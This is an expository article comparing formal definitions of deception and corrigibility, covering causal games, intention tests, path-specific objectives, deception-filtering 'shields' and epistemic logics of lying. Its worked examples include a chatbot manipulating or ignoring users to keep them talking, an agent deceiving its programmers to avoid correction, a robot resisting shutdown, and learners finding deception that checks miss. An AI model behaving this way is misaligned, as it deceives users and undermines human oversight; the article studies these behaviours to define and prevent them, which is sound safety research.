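# Formal definitions of deception and corrigibility: causal games, epistemic logic, information theory and utility indifference compared

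## The two notions and the languages used to define them

AI safety researchers want exact definitions of deception and corrigibility. Roughly, an agent deceives someone when it intentionally causes them to believe something false, and it is corrigible when it accepts and assists human correction, including shutdown. Computer scientists, logicians and philosophers have proposed formal definitions of both in several mathematical languages, and these definitions sometimes classify the same case differently.

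An example in *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) involves both deception and corrigibility. A future, highly competent chatbot is trained with rewards for the time a person spends talking to it. It can keep a user who would be better off leaving in two ways. It can shape the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or it can ignore the request, for instance by opening a new chat window. The user controls the chatbot only if it does neither. A chatbot that has talked its user out of asking may still obey every request it receives, so obedience alone is a poor measure of control.

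### The informal targets

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The word "intentionally" rules out accidents. For example, if Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis, she has caused a false belief without deceiving him. The requirement that the deceiver know or believe that the belief is false rules out honest mistakes. Because "deceive" is a success verb, a trick that fools nobody is only an attempt to deceive.

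This definition does not require a false statement, or any statement at all. A householder can deceive a thief by packing a bag as if for a holiday. Suppose Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week. She can deceive him by answering, truthfully, that her ex has had mononucleosis for two weeks, and leaving out that she had a date with her ex the night before. On the traditional view, a liar must make a statement that she believes is false to someone she intends to believe it, but she has lied whether or not she deceives that person. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is untrue, but the comrade turns out to be there, so the prisoner has lied without deceiving them about the hiding place.

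Philosophers dispute several details of the definition, some of which matter a good deal for machines. Thomas Carson weakens the belief condition by requiring only that the deceiver not believe the claim is true. Suppose Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, when it is in fact dangerous. Carson counts this as deception, but the traditional definition does not. A chatbot that says whatever keeps people talking, with no belief about whether it is true, would be in Michael's position. Some proposals also count sustaining a false belief as deception, and others require the deceiver to work by supplying evidence, which rules out planting a belief by brain surgery. The widest definitions also count preventing someone from learning a truth, or merely letting them remain ignorant of it, which critics would describe as leaving a person in the dark.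 Under these definitions, a chatbot that never mentions its stop command may well deceive its user, though it does not under the narrow one.

Corrigibility has a much shorter history. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and list four criteria as a minimum:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
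2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least to notify the programmers.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems, so any agent that it creates must be corrigible too.

Non-deception is on the list because an agent can use deception to escape correction. Suppose an agent maximises a utility function U and learns that its programmers meant to give it a different one, U\*. Switching to U\* is a bad outcome according to U, so by default the agent has an incentive to keep the programmers from noticing the difference.

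A complete definition of corrigibility therefore contains a definition of deception, which must cover failed attempts as well as successful ones because the corrigibility criterion forbids the attempt itself. The traditional definition of deception covers only attempts that succeed. If a programmer sees through an agent's false report, the agent has deceived nobody under that definition, but it has still failed the corrigibility criterion.

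Much of the later work sets this problem aside. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates the four criteria but considers only issues close to the first, leaving out non-deception, repair and preservation. He treats a formulation by the philosopher Elliott Thornley as a leading one. In it, the task is to design agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, do not try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. This formulation covers deception only as one means of influencing whether the button is pressed, so an agent that lied to its programmers about everything else would still satisfy it.

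Soares and colleagues also warn against writing a definition of deception into the agent's utility function as a penalty. An agent with a reason to mislead its programmers would still have that reason, and would look for exotic ways of affecting their beliefs that did not match the penalised description. They prefer to build a system that never has the incentive. The warning also explains why odd counterexamples, which in philosophy show only that a definition is flawed, deserve attention here. If the definition is used as a penalty, the agent gains by finding them.

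### Causal diagrams with decisions in them

Several of the formal definitions use a *structural causal influence model*, which is a causal diagram with equations in which some variables are an agent's decisions and some are its utilities. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, set out the version that later authors build on. A cut-down chatbot, with invented numbers, shows the parts:

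```
  L ----------> H ----------> U
  :             ^
  :             |
  : . . > D ----+
```

L is a chance variable: the user enjoys the conversation (L = 1) or does not (L = 0). D is the chatbot's decision whether to press the user to stay (D = 1) or not (D = 0). H is the user's response, either to carry on (H = 1) or to ask the chatbot to stop (H = 0). In this small version, the chatbot cannot ignore a request to stop. U is the chatbot's utility and equals H. Solid arrows stand for causal influence. The dotted arrow into D is an *information link*, which means the chatbot can observe L before it decides, say from the tone of the user's early messages.

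All the randomness in the model comes from two background variables that the diagram leaves out. One determines whether the user enjoys the conversation, and the other determines whether the user is persuadable. They are independent fair coin flips. Under the equation for H, the user carries on if L = 1, or if D = 1 and the user is persuadable. A *setting* assigns a value to every background variable, so there are four settings, each with probability 1/4.

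Every variable except D now has an equation. D gets one only when the agent adopts a *policy*, a rule that turns the agent's observations into a decision. Adding a policy gives an ordinary causal model, in which each setting determines the value of every variable. Suppose the chatbot's policy is to press exactly those users who are not enjoying themselves.

| Setting | D under the policy | H under the policy | H if D is set to 0 | H if D is set to 1 |
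|---|---|---|---|---|
| enjoys it, persuadable | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| enjoys it, not persuadable | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bored, persuadable | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| bored, not persuadable | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The policy earns an expected utility of 3/4, against 1/2 for never pressing anyone. No policy does better, although pressing everybody does equally well.

Suppose an analyst has only the chat logs. Half of the users the chatbot pressed carried on, compared with all of those it left alone. This comparison rests on *observing* D. An *intervention*, written do(D = 1), replaces whatever rule governs D with the constant 1 and leaves every other equation unchanged. Under do(D = 1), three users in four carry on, compared with two in four under do(D = 0). Pressing therefore makes users more likely to carry on, even though the pressed users in the logs carried on less often. The two comparisons differ because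 the chatbot reacts to boredom, so seeing that it pressed a user is evidence that the user was bored. Setting D by hand cuts the information link, so the value of D no longer gives any information about L.

A counterfactual query combines an observation with an intervention. For example, given that the chatbot pressed a particular user and the user stayed, would that user have stayed without being pressed? Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) review the standard three-step procedure for answering such queries in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. The first step uses the observation to narrow down the settings, which here leaves only "bored, persuadable". The second step makes the intervention, do(D = 0). The third step works out the result, H = 0, which means this user would have asked to stop. Definitions of intention and influence rely heavily on such questions, and we cannot answer them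 from either the logs or the average effect of pressing.

A *structural causal game* is the same kind of model with several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. Hammond and colleagues illustrate the underlying structure with a job market. A worker is either hard-working or lazy and chooses whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system then decides whether to offer the worker a job. The system has access to the worker's education but not temperament, so the diagram has no arrow from temperament to the hiring decision. A job adds 5 to the worker's utility, while university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 from turning a hard worker away.

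If the firm hires only graduates, both types do better by going to university, since a hard worker nets 4 and a lazy one 3, against 0 for staying at home. The degree then carries no information about temperament. With these payoffs, the firm still does best to hire graduates so long as more than a third of workers are hard-working. The arrangement is then a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The chatbot model also becomes a game once the user's request H is a decision and the user, like the chatbot, has a utility. In a game, the one deceived can be a second agent who reasons about the first.

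Interventions need more care when a model contains agents, because agents can adapt to them. *Discovering Agents* (2022) distinguishes interventions made before the agents select their policies from interventions made afterwards. Suppose someone fixes H = 1, so that the user carries on whatever happens. If this happens after the chatbot has selected its policy, the chatbot keeps pressing bored users, even though they would carry on anyway. If it happens before, the chatbot may stop, because it gains nothing by pressing. If pressing has some disadvantage for the chatbot, whether it stops is evidence about what the pressing was for.

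### What the other languages start from

Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, defines belief in terms of possible worlds, so that an agent believes whatever is true in every world it considers possible. Approaches based on information theory start from the probabilities of states of the world given a signal. Under these approaches, a message can be misleading because of how it shifts the receiver's probabilities, and the definition may not need to mention anyone's intentions. Researchers working on corrigibility often start from the agent's utilities or preferences and look for conditions on them under which the agent gains nothing by interfering with its own shutdown.

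*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) argues that epistemic logics are hard to apply to trained systems because they usually take intention as a primitive notion and do not combine easily with statistical learning. Taking intention as primitive also leaves it unexplained. The causal approach must define intention in terms of decisions, utilities and interventions, and that definition is open to dispute.

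### Behaviour, reason and result

Formal definitions also differ in whether they concern what an agent does, why it does it, or what results.

The same behaviour can have different reasons and different results. For example, a chatbot might tell a user who is about to leave that closing the window will delete her work, which is false. The behaviour is sending that message. The reason might be that the message keeps users talking, or that the chatbot has outdated information about the software and a warning seemed useful. The result depends on the user, who may believe the message and stay, or know it is false and leave. The traditional definition of deception combines a reason with a result and places almost no restriction on behaviour. The four criteria for corrigibility cover all three. Assisting with shutdown is mostly a matter of behaviour, the ban on attempts to deceive is about reasons,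 and preserving the programmers' ability to correct the system is about a result.

Reasons are the hardest of these to define. Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Only the money is his reason. They test whether an outcome is a reason by supposing that it is guaranteed and checking whether the agent would still act the same way. Bob would no longer want to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still want to if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. This approach defines a reason by how the agent's choices would change, not as a hidden mental episode, and under certain assumptions an observer can infer it from behaviour alone.

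Carey and Everitt, by contrast, define their variant of corrigibility by the agent's behaviour and its consequences, though they note that the original notion is partly about intentions, since it forbids *attempts* to deceive. They argue that their kind of definition is easier to test because it requires neither access to the agent's internals nor the assumption that the agent maximises a utility function. A drawback of including consequences is that the property belongs to the agent and the human jointly. For example, a chatbot sending the same messages can meet the definition with an attentive user but fail it with a credulous one.

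## Deception defined in causal games

In the causal definition, deception requires a deceiver with an intention and a target with a false belief. The intention and the belief depend only on how the agents act and would act in other circumstances. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates this definition from earlier work by Ward and others and tries it out on two small structural causal games.

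In the *war game*, a signaller S faces a target T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats, and T sees this before deciding whether to attack. T gains 1 for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong S alone, and nothing otherwise. S gains 2 if T does not attack, and also gains 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

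In one Nash equilibrium, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. T therefore learns nothing about S from seeing it defend, but still makes the right choice nine times in ten by not attacking.

### Belief as behaviour

A proposition is any statement about the values of the variables, such as "S is strong". An agent has a *behavioural belief* in a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition is false. For example, T does not attack when it sees S defend. T would also hold back if it had observed that S was strong, but would attack if it had observed that S was weak. T therefore believes that S is strong when it sees S defend, and this belief is false if S is weak.

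This notion of belief has no degrees. T would also hold back if only six signallers in ten were strong, and it would then count as believing just as fully that S is strong. An agent whose behaviour does not depend on a proposition has no belief about it. If T had orders never to attack anyone, it would have no belief about S's strength, whatever its officers thought privately. The definition departs from the everyday idea of belief, but it lets an observer ascribe beliefs to a system without inspecting its internals.

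### What an agent intends

Ward and colleagues give three versions of their definition of intention. In the simplest, which Bob's garage fire illustrated, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action would become just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. By this test, Bob intends to get the insurance money but not to destroy Alice's car.

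The test also counts the means to an end as intended. A robot that fetches coffee may need to acquire beans, operate the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. The robot intends each of these steps because it could skip any step that was certain to happen without its effort. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) had listed this kind of consistency between means and ends among the requirements for a definition of intent that the law could use.

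Ashton also wants judgements of intent to depend on what the agent believes. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, but is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In Louis's causal model, the uncle and the pedestrian are different people, so although he wanted his uncle dead, he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

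Ward and colleagues deliberately leave out one of Ashton's requirements. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance may not want the passengers to die, but the law can still treat their deaths as intended because they were almost certain. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton adds this broader category, called oblique intent, to two earlier formal accounts and argues that a narrow definition of intent can excuse unacceptable outcomes as side effects. Under the broader definition, Bob probably intended to destroy Alice's car.

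The simple test fails when an agent acts for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each benefit is worth 2 to her and donating costs 3, so it leaves her 3 better off. If she were sure of one benefit without donating, keeping her money would be worth only 2, and she would still donate. By the simple test, she therefore intends none of the three. But if she were sure of any two, keeping her money would be worth 4, and she would not donate.

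The second version therefore counts an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that together pass the test, provided that no smaller part of the set would pass. Each of Alice's three benefits belongs to a pair that meets this condition, so she intends all three. Donating also puts her on the charity's mailing list, which she does not care about. Adding this outcome to a pair makes the set larger than it needs to be, so joining the mailing list remains unintended.

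The third version of the definition handles cases where an agent gets the result it wanted by luck. Suppose a spy in an enemy navy sends signals that lead submarines into minefields, which may lie to the east or the west. When the mines are in the east, the spy intentionally causes a submarine to go east. But if the signal does not arrive, the submarine may pick a direction at random and hit the mines anyway, a result the spy wanted but did not cause. The definition must therefore apply to particular settings, and it must use no more of them than it needs.

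In full, suppose an agent follows a policy π and could have followed some other policy from a *reference set* of alternatives. It intentionally causes the outcome of a variable O in a setting e if, for some alternative policy π′,

> expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ when certain variables, in certain settings, keep the values they would have under π.

The variables must include O, the settings chosen for O must include e, and no smaller choice of variables or settings may satisfy the inequality. Ward and colleagues call the operation on the right-hand side a *contextual intervention* because it fixes a variable only in some settings.

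In the chatbot example from the previous section, pressing bored users raises the chatbot's expected utility from 1/2 to 3/4, and the whole gain comes from the one setting where the user is bored but persuadable. If the chatbot never pressed anyone but the user in that setting carried on anyway, its expected utility would also be 3/4, so the inequality holds. The chatbot therefore intentionally causes bored, persuadable users to carry on. It does not intentionally cause contented users to do so, even though it gains just as much utility when they carry on.

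### Putting the definition together

S deceives T about a proposition if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false;
3. S does not believe the proposition.

To apply this to the war game, we need to know whether S intends T not to attack. The table gives S's expected utility for each of its four policies, first against T's equilibrium policy and then assuming T never attacks.

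| S's policy | T attacks if S retreats | T never attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Honest: defend if strong, retreat if weak | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Always retreat | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Retreat if strong, defend if weak | 0.2 | 2.0 |

If S always defends, T never attacks, so S earns 2 every time for avoiding an attack and 1 nine times in ten for a suitable action, an average of 2.9. If S is honest, it earns 3 when it is strong but only 1 when it is weak, because T then attacks, and the average is 2.8. If T were certain not to attack, honesty would earn 3 and S would prefer it. S therefore always defends, instead of being honest, in order to stop T from attacking.

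The certainty is needed only when S is weak. T already leaves a strong S alone under the honest policy, so S intentionally causes T to hold back only when S is weak. In that case, T also falsely believes that S is strong, and S does not share this belief. All the conditions for deception hold, so S deceives T whenever S is weak.

If S is weak with probability p, its expected utility is 3 − p from always defending and 3 − 2p from honesty, so S gains by always defending however rare weak signallers are. However, T refrains from attacking only while p is below one half, because above that it does better to attack everyone who defends.

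The result also depends on which alternative policies are considered. If the only alternative were always retreating, a guarantee against attack would raise that policy's value to just 2.1, still below 2.9, so avoiding an attack would no longer be enough by itself to count as S's reason. An analyst applying the definition must therefore decide what the agent could have done instead, and for deception the natural comparison is an honest policy.

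The traditional definition requires the deceiver to cause a false belief, but here S has to cause a decision. These requirements are similar because T's belief consists of how it decides. Suppose S paid T so much to stay away that T would not attack even if it saw that S was weak. S would have caused T's decision, but T would no longer act on any belief about S's strength, so S would not have deceived T about it.

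Requiring that S *not believe* the proposition is weaker than requiring S to believe it is false, and matches Carson's version of the condition. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which urges researchers to be careful with mental language about AI, sets a higher standard by requiring a deceiver to privately keep an accurate representation of the facts while misleading someone else.

The war game shows why the higher standard is hard to use in a behavioural definition. S always defends, so its behaviour does not depend on its strength. By the test for belief, S therefore believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak, even though it has observed which it is. If the definition required S to believe that it was weak, S's consistent bluffing would prevent it from counting as a deceiver.

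Other researchers define deception without intention. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) requires only that a signal systematically induces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour, so that deception can be detected without presupposing mental states. The concern about mental states applies less to Ward and colleagues, who define intention in terms of what an agent would do if certain outcomes were fixed. But to apply their definition, an analyst must know how the agent would respond to changes that may never have happened, while the survey's definition requires knowing only the signal's effects. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, report that in a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39% gave no formal definition of deception.

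Leaving out oblique intent also affects what counts as deception. Suppose a sales chatbot persuades a customer to buy a new insurance policy, and its pitch also, almost inevitably, leads her to believe that the new policy covers her car and to cancel her old policy. The chatbot gains nothing from the cancellation, so it intentionally caused the purchase but not the cancellation. By this definition it has not deceived her with respect to the cancellation, though a court might well disagree.

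### What the definition of intention repairs

Ward and colleagues took the central idea from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). In that paper, an agent *intends to affect* a set of variables if fixing them at the values its action would give them makes an alternative action at least as good, and no smaller set would do. The definition so far does not specify which outcome the agent wants. A robotic surgeon that performs a risky operation on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but it could want the patient to live or to die.

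Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that the agent *intends to bring about* an outcome if it intends to affect the variable and the outcome is the best for it among those it considers possible. This definition gives the right answer for the surgeon but fails in other cases. Suppose a video recommender earns most when the user falls asleep with the app running, but cannot influence whether that happens. Because a sleeping user is the best possible outcome, the definition implies that the recommender intends to bring that about and does not intend the ordinary watching that its addictive videos produce. Ward and colleagues reverse both conclusions by dropping the comparison with the best outcome and looking at what the agent's policy changes in each setting.

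They also prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an *actual cause* of the outcome in the agent's own model of the world. Roughly, this means the decision and the outcome both occurred, and a different decision would have prevented the outcome, perhaps with some other facts held as they were. The proof relies on the minimality condition. If the outcome in some setting would have been the same under the alternative policy, fixing it there changes nothing, so the condition excludes that setting. An agent therefore never intentionally causes something that it believes it cannot influence.

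The minimality condition can give odd results. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies for an exam, which lowers her utility by 1, to get good grades worth 10 and a job worth another 10. Studying is worth 19 in total. If the grades were guaranteed whether or not she studied, the job would follow and not studying would be worth 20, so she intends the grades. If only the job were guaranteed, not studying would be worth just 10. The job therefore never appears in a minimal set, so by the definition she does not intend to get it. Ward and colleagues keep the minimality condition, and their definition gives the same result in a model with a single utility variable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's remedy is to add a separate variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring, after which she intends both. This works, but it makes the result depend on how finely the analyst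 divides the world into variables.

The choice of reference set can also change what an agent counts as intending. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Daniel is a philanthropist who values each school and each clinic at 1. He can fund 5 schools and 4 clinics, or 2 schools and 5 clinics, with an overhead of 1 either way, and he picks the first programme. When the second programme is the alternative, he appears to intend only to support schools, because he would switch to it for the extra clinic if the 5 schools were guaranteed either way. When the only alternative is to do nothing, he counts as intending to support both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore let the analyst choose the reference set, and suggest comparing an action with the default or with what society regards as the moral choice.

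### Intention without access to beliefs

The definition so far is subjective because it uses the agent's own world model and utilities, which an observer usually doesn't know. Ward and colleagues therefore define a behavioural version, in which the observer fixes certain outcomes in the real environment and checks whether the agent changes its policy. In the war game, an observer who didn't know S's payoffs could ensure that T never attacked a weak S, then see whether S became honest.

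Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions coincide under two assumptions. The agent must be *robustly optimal*, meaning that it maximises expected utility under every intervention, including the observer's. It must also depart from the alternative policy only if it gains strictly more by doing so.

The chatbot shows why the assumption about ties is needed. When users who are bored but persuadable are certain to carry on, pressing them and leaving them alone are both worth 3/4. If the chatbot kept pressing them out of indifference, it would look as if it had never intended to keep them. The robust optimality assumption rules out an agent that keeps acting from habit after its reason has gone. Without these assumptions, the behavioural test can also ascribe too much intention, since any system that changes its policy when an outcome is fixed will pass. Researchers have applied this behavioural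 version to trained models, where both assumptions hold only approximately.

### Incentives and the paths behind them

Before training a system, designers usually want to know whether it will have a reason to deceive. They can check using *instrumental control incentives*, which Everitt and colleagues define for models with a single decision. An agent has such an incentive over a variable X if, under every optimal policy, its expected utility would change if X responded as though the agent had made some other decision, while everything else responded to its actual decision. In other words, the agent's decision affects its utility partly through X.

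With T's policy held fixed, the war game becomes a model of this kind. A weak S that defends earns 2. If T reacted as though S had retreated, T would attack and S would earn nothing. A strong S would drop from 3 to 1 in the same way. S therefore has an instrumental control incentive over T's decision whether it is weak or strong. Compared with honesty, however, S intentionally causes T to hold back only when S is weak. The two results can differ because the incentive depends on whether control over a variable matters to an optimal agent, while intention depends on why the agent chose this policy instead of another.

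Despite this difference, an agent can have an instrumental control incentive over a variable, or intentionally cause one of its outcomes, only if the causal diagram has a directed path from the agent's decision to the variable and from the variable to the agent's utility. A designer who finds no such path can therefore rule out the intention from the diagram alone. If the path exists, at least some equations for the diagram will produce the incentive and the intention.

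Everitt and colleagues apply this to a recommender that can raise its click rate by changing users' opinions. They propose rewarding it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. This removes the path through opinions to utility, so changing a user's opinions doesn't increase the recommender's reward.

### Removing the path

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises this kind of redesign. It calls part of an environment *delicate*, such as perhaps a person's political beliefs, if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate influence. A *path-specific objective* scores an action by the utility it would produce if the delicate variables took the values they would have had under some default action. The agent can still affect these variables, but it gains nothing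 from doing so.

In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but someone is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent does this and gets 10. Under a path-specific objective that treats the person's position as delicate, the agent scores its options as if the person stayed on the path, so pushing them gains it nothing and it takes the long path. The agent still responds to where the person actually is, so if it makes a random move one time in ten, it sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident and then takes the short path, which raises its average reward to 1.43.

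The method removes a motive, so it protects people only if unmotivated behaviour is safe. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulated recommender system whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. The objectives are also hard to calculate outside a simulator. For effects that take more than one time step, experiments cannot identify the quantities involved without further assumptions.

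Sahbane and colleagues apply the method to the war game by cutting the link from S's decision to T's during training. The only utility S can then gain is the 1 for a suitable action, so it learns the honest policy. This result depends on S's other preferences, however. If a weak S preferred to defend, the same training would teach it to always defend. T would be as wrong about S as before, but this would not count as deception because S would no longer be defending in order to influence T.

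Cutting the link also prevents S from influencing T in helpful ways, and the second game shows how harmful this can be. In the *reporting game*, X is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and T has to bet on its value. S sees X and sends T a report. S gains something when T bets correctly. But S also sees a variable Y, which equals 1 with probability 0.1, and when Y = 1, S gains more if T bets on the next number up (or on 0 if X is 2). An honest S always reports X, while a deceptive S reports the next number whenever Y = 1. T still does best to follow the reports, because even the deceptive S tells the truth nine times in ten.

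With the link cut, S cannot affect its own utility, because it can gain only through T's bet. Every policy is equally good for S, and T has no information about X, so T can only guess and will be right one time in three. The method prevents occasional false reports only by making true reports useless too.

### Filtering out deceptive policies

Sahbane and colleagues' alternative is *shielding*, which leaves the link in place and checks each policy before S adopts it. Training starts from a reference policy that the designers know to be safe. When the learning algorithm finds a better policy, the shield checks it in every setting of the game. It rejects the policy if, in any setting, S intends to cause T's decision, T believes the chosen proposition, S does not believe it, and the proposition is false. Otherwise, the new policy becomes the reference for the next comparison.

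Without either remedy, S learned the deceptive policy in both games, whereas with shielding it learned the best honest policy. Path-specific objectives also produced the best honest policy in the war game, but not in the reporting game, where shielding let S keep sending useful reports. In the war game, honesty lowers S's utility by only 0.1, from 2.9 to 2.8.

These results are a proof of concept. Both games have a single time step, T's policy is fixed, and the best policies are easy to work out by hand. Checking every setting guarantees a correct verdict in games this small but may be impossible in realistic ones. Sahbane and colleagues also do not know whether the method would reliably converge on good policies in realistic games. Someone must also supply the initial safe policy and the proposition to check, so a shield that checks only for deception about X would allow a policy that deceives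 T about something else.

Shielding also leaves S with an incentive to deceive T in both games, because it only rejects policies that match the definition. A more capable learner would do best to find a policy that misleads T in a way the definition misses, which is close to what Soares and colleagues warned about. Path-specific objectives avoid this problem by removing the gain from deception, but in the reporting game that gain comes through the same link as the gain from honest reporting.

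## Lying and deception in epistemic logic

Under the behavioural definition, the weak signaller in the war game has no belief about its own strength. Epistemic logic defines belief separately from action. The signaller has seen that it is weak, so it believes that it is weak, whatever it does next. This makes it easy to describe an agent that believes one thing and says another.

### Belief as truth in every possible world

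Suppose a chatbot, i, warns a departing user, j, that closing the window will delete her work. Call this claim p. It is false, and the chatbot knows this, but the user doesn't know whether it is true. A model of this situation needs two *possible worlds*: F, the actual world, where p is false, and T, where p is true. Each agent has an *accessibility relation*, which gives the worlds that the agent considers possible at each world.

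| | Considers possible in F (actual) | Considers possible in T |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, i | F | T |
| User, j | F and T | F and T |

B_i p ("i believes that p") is true in a world if p is true in every world that i considers possible there. In F, the chatbot considers only F possible, so it believes ¬p ("not p"). The user considers both worlds possible, so she believes neither p nor ¬p.

The nested belief B_j B_i p is true in F if B_i p is true in every world the user considers possible. B_i p is true in T but not in F, so the user does not believe that the chatbot believes p. The chatbot believes p in T and ¬p in F, so she does believe that it has a definite opinion, which gives her some reason to listen to it.

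Logicians usually require beliefs to satisfy the axioms of a system called KD45. In these axioms, φ and ψ stand for any statements, including statements about beliefs, and ⊥ is a contradiction.

- **K:** if B_i φ and B_i (φ → ψ), then B_i ψ. Agents believe whatever follows from their beliefs.
- **D:** ¬B_i ⊥. Agents do not believe contradictions.
- **4:** if B_i φ, then B_i B_i φ. Agents know what they believe.
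- **5:** if ¬B_i φ, then B_i ¬B_i φ. Agents know what they do not believe.

K holds in every model of this kind. D holds if an agent always considers at least one world possible. Axioms 4 and 5 hold if, in each world that an agent considers possible, it considers the same worlds possible as it actually does. None of the axioms requires beliefs to be true, so an agent can fail to consider the actual world possible and may then have false beliefs.

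### Truthful, lying and bluffing announcements

Van Ditmarsch, in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, classifies announcements by what the speaker believes beforehand. When i announces φ, the announcement is:

- *truthful* if B_i φ;
- *lying* if B_i ¬φ;
- *bluffing* if i believes neither φ nor ¬φ.

A mistaken speaker can make a truthful announcement that is false, and a lie can turn out to be true. Sartre's prisoner lies when he says that his comrade is in the cemetery, because he believes the comrade is elsewhere, but the comrade is in fact there. Michael is bluffing when he tells Gertrude that the bridge is safe, because he has no opinion about whether it is. Van Ditmarsch regards the intention to be believed as part of lying but does not include it in the logic.

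Whether a statement is bluffing or lying can depend on its wording. Suppose the chatbot has no idea whether closing the window deletes the user's work. It is bluffing if it says "this will delete your work". But by axiom 5 it believes that it has no such belief, so it is lying if it says "I believe this will delete your work". Van Ditmarsch prefers to call both statements bluffing, and gives a procedure for rewriting an announcement to remove the speaker's beliefs about itself before classifying it.

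### How a believed lie changes the hearer's beliefs

In van Ditmarsch's basic logic, hearers believe everything they are told. After i announces φ, each hearer rules out every world in which i does not believe φ. The speaker's accessibility relation stays the same. When the chatbot announces p, the user rules out F, because in F the chatbot does not believe p.

| After the lie | Considers possible in F (actual) | Considers possible in T |
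|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, i | F | T |
| User, j | T | T |

In F, the user now falsely believes p. She also believes that the chatbot believes p, because the chatbot believes p in T. The chatbot still believes ¬p, and believes that the user believes p.

The same change would follow if T were the actual world and the chatbot were telling the truth. In general, after i lies that φ, the hearer believes ψ if and only if she believed before the lie that ψ would hold after a truthful announcement of φ. Rules like this one let us rewrite any statement about the effects of announcements as a statement about beliefs alone. Van Ditmarsch uses this to prove that the logic has a complete set of axioms, meaning every formula true in all the models has a proof.

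Older logics of truthful announcements delete every world in which the announcement is false. This fails for lies because it would delete the actual world. Van Ditmarsch and three co-authors had addressed this in *On the Logic of Lying*, where the liar is an observer outside the model and listeners take the observer's beliefs to be the truth. But that approach does not extend to a liar inside the model. If an outside observer falsely announced "the chatbot believes p", everyone, including the chatbot, would rule out F, and the chatbot would then consider no world possible.

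### When the hearer already believes the opposite

If the user already believes that her work is safe, then in F she considers only F possible. When the chatbot announces p, she rules out F and has no possible worlds left. Every statement is trivially true in all of her possible worlds, because there are none, so she believes everything. Axiom D fails because she believes both p and ¬p. The same happens to a user who has believed the lie and then receives proof that it was false.

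One solution is to make hearers *sceptical*, so that they reject any announcement that contradicts what they believe. A rejected lie can still change what the hearer believes about the speaker. Van Ditmarsch illustrates this with an old riddle in which Anne and Bill each privately learn a whole number, from 0 upwards, and both know that the numbers are one apart. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3, and Anne lies by saying, "I know your number."

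Bill thinks that Anne has 2 or 4. She could not know his number in either case, so he doesn't believe her. If she had 4, she would think that he had 3 or 5 and realise that he was bound to reject the claim. If she had 2, she would think that he might have 1, in which case he would believe her and conclude that she had 0. Bill therefore has an informal reason to think that Anne has 2.

In another version, Anne begins by truthfully saying that she does not know Bill's number, which rules out her having 0. Bill then lies that he knows hers. He could not know it if he had 3, so Anne concludes that he has 1 and says that she now knows his number. She would not have said this if she had 4, so Bill learns that she has 2. His statement was a lie when he made it but is now true, so a definition of lying has to use the speaker's beliefs at the time of speaking.

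Scepticism prevents contradictions, but a sceptical hearer can never correct a false belief by listening to someone else. Van Ditmarsch's other solution is to add a *plausibility ordering*, which ranks the worlds an agent cannot rule out. The agent believes whatever is true in the most plausible ones.

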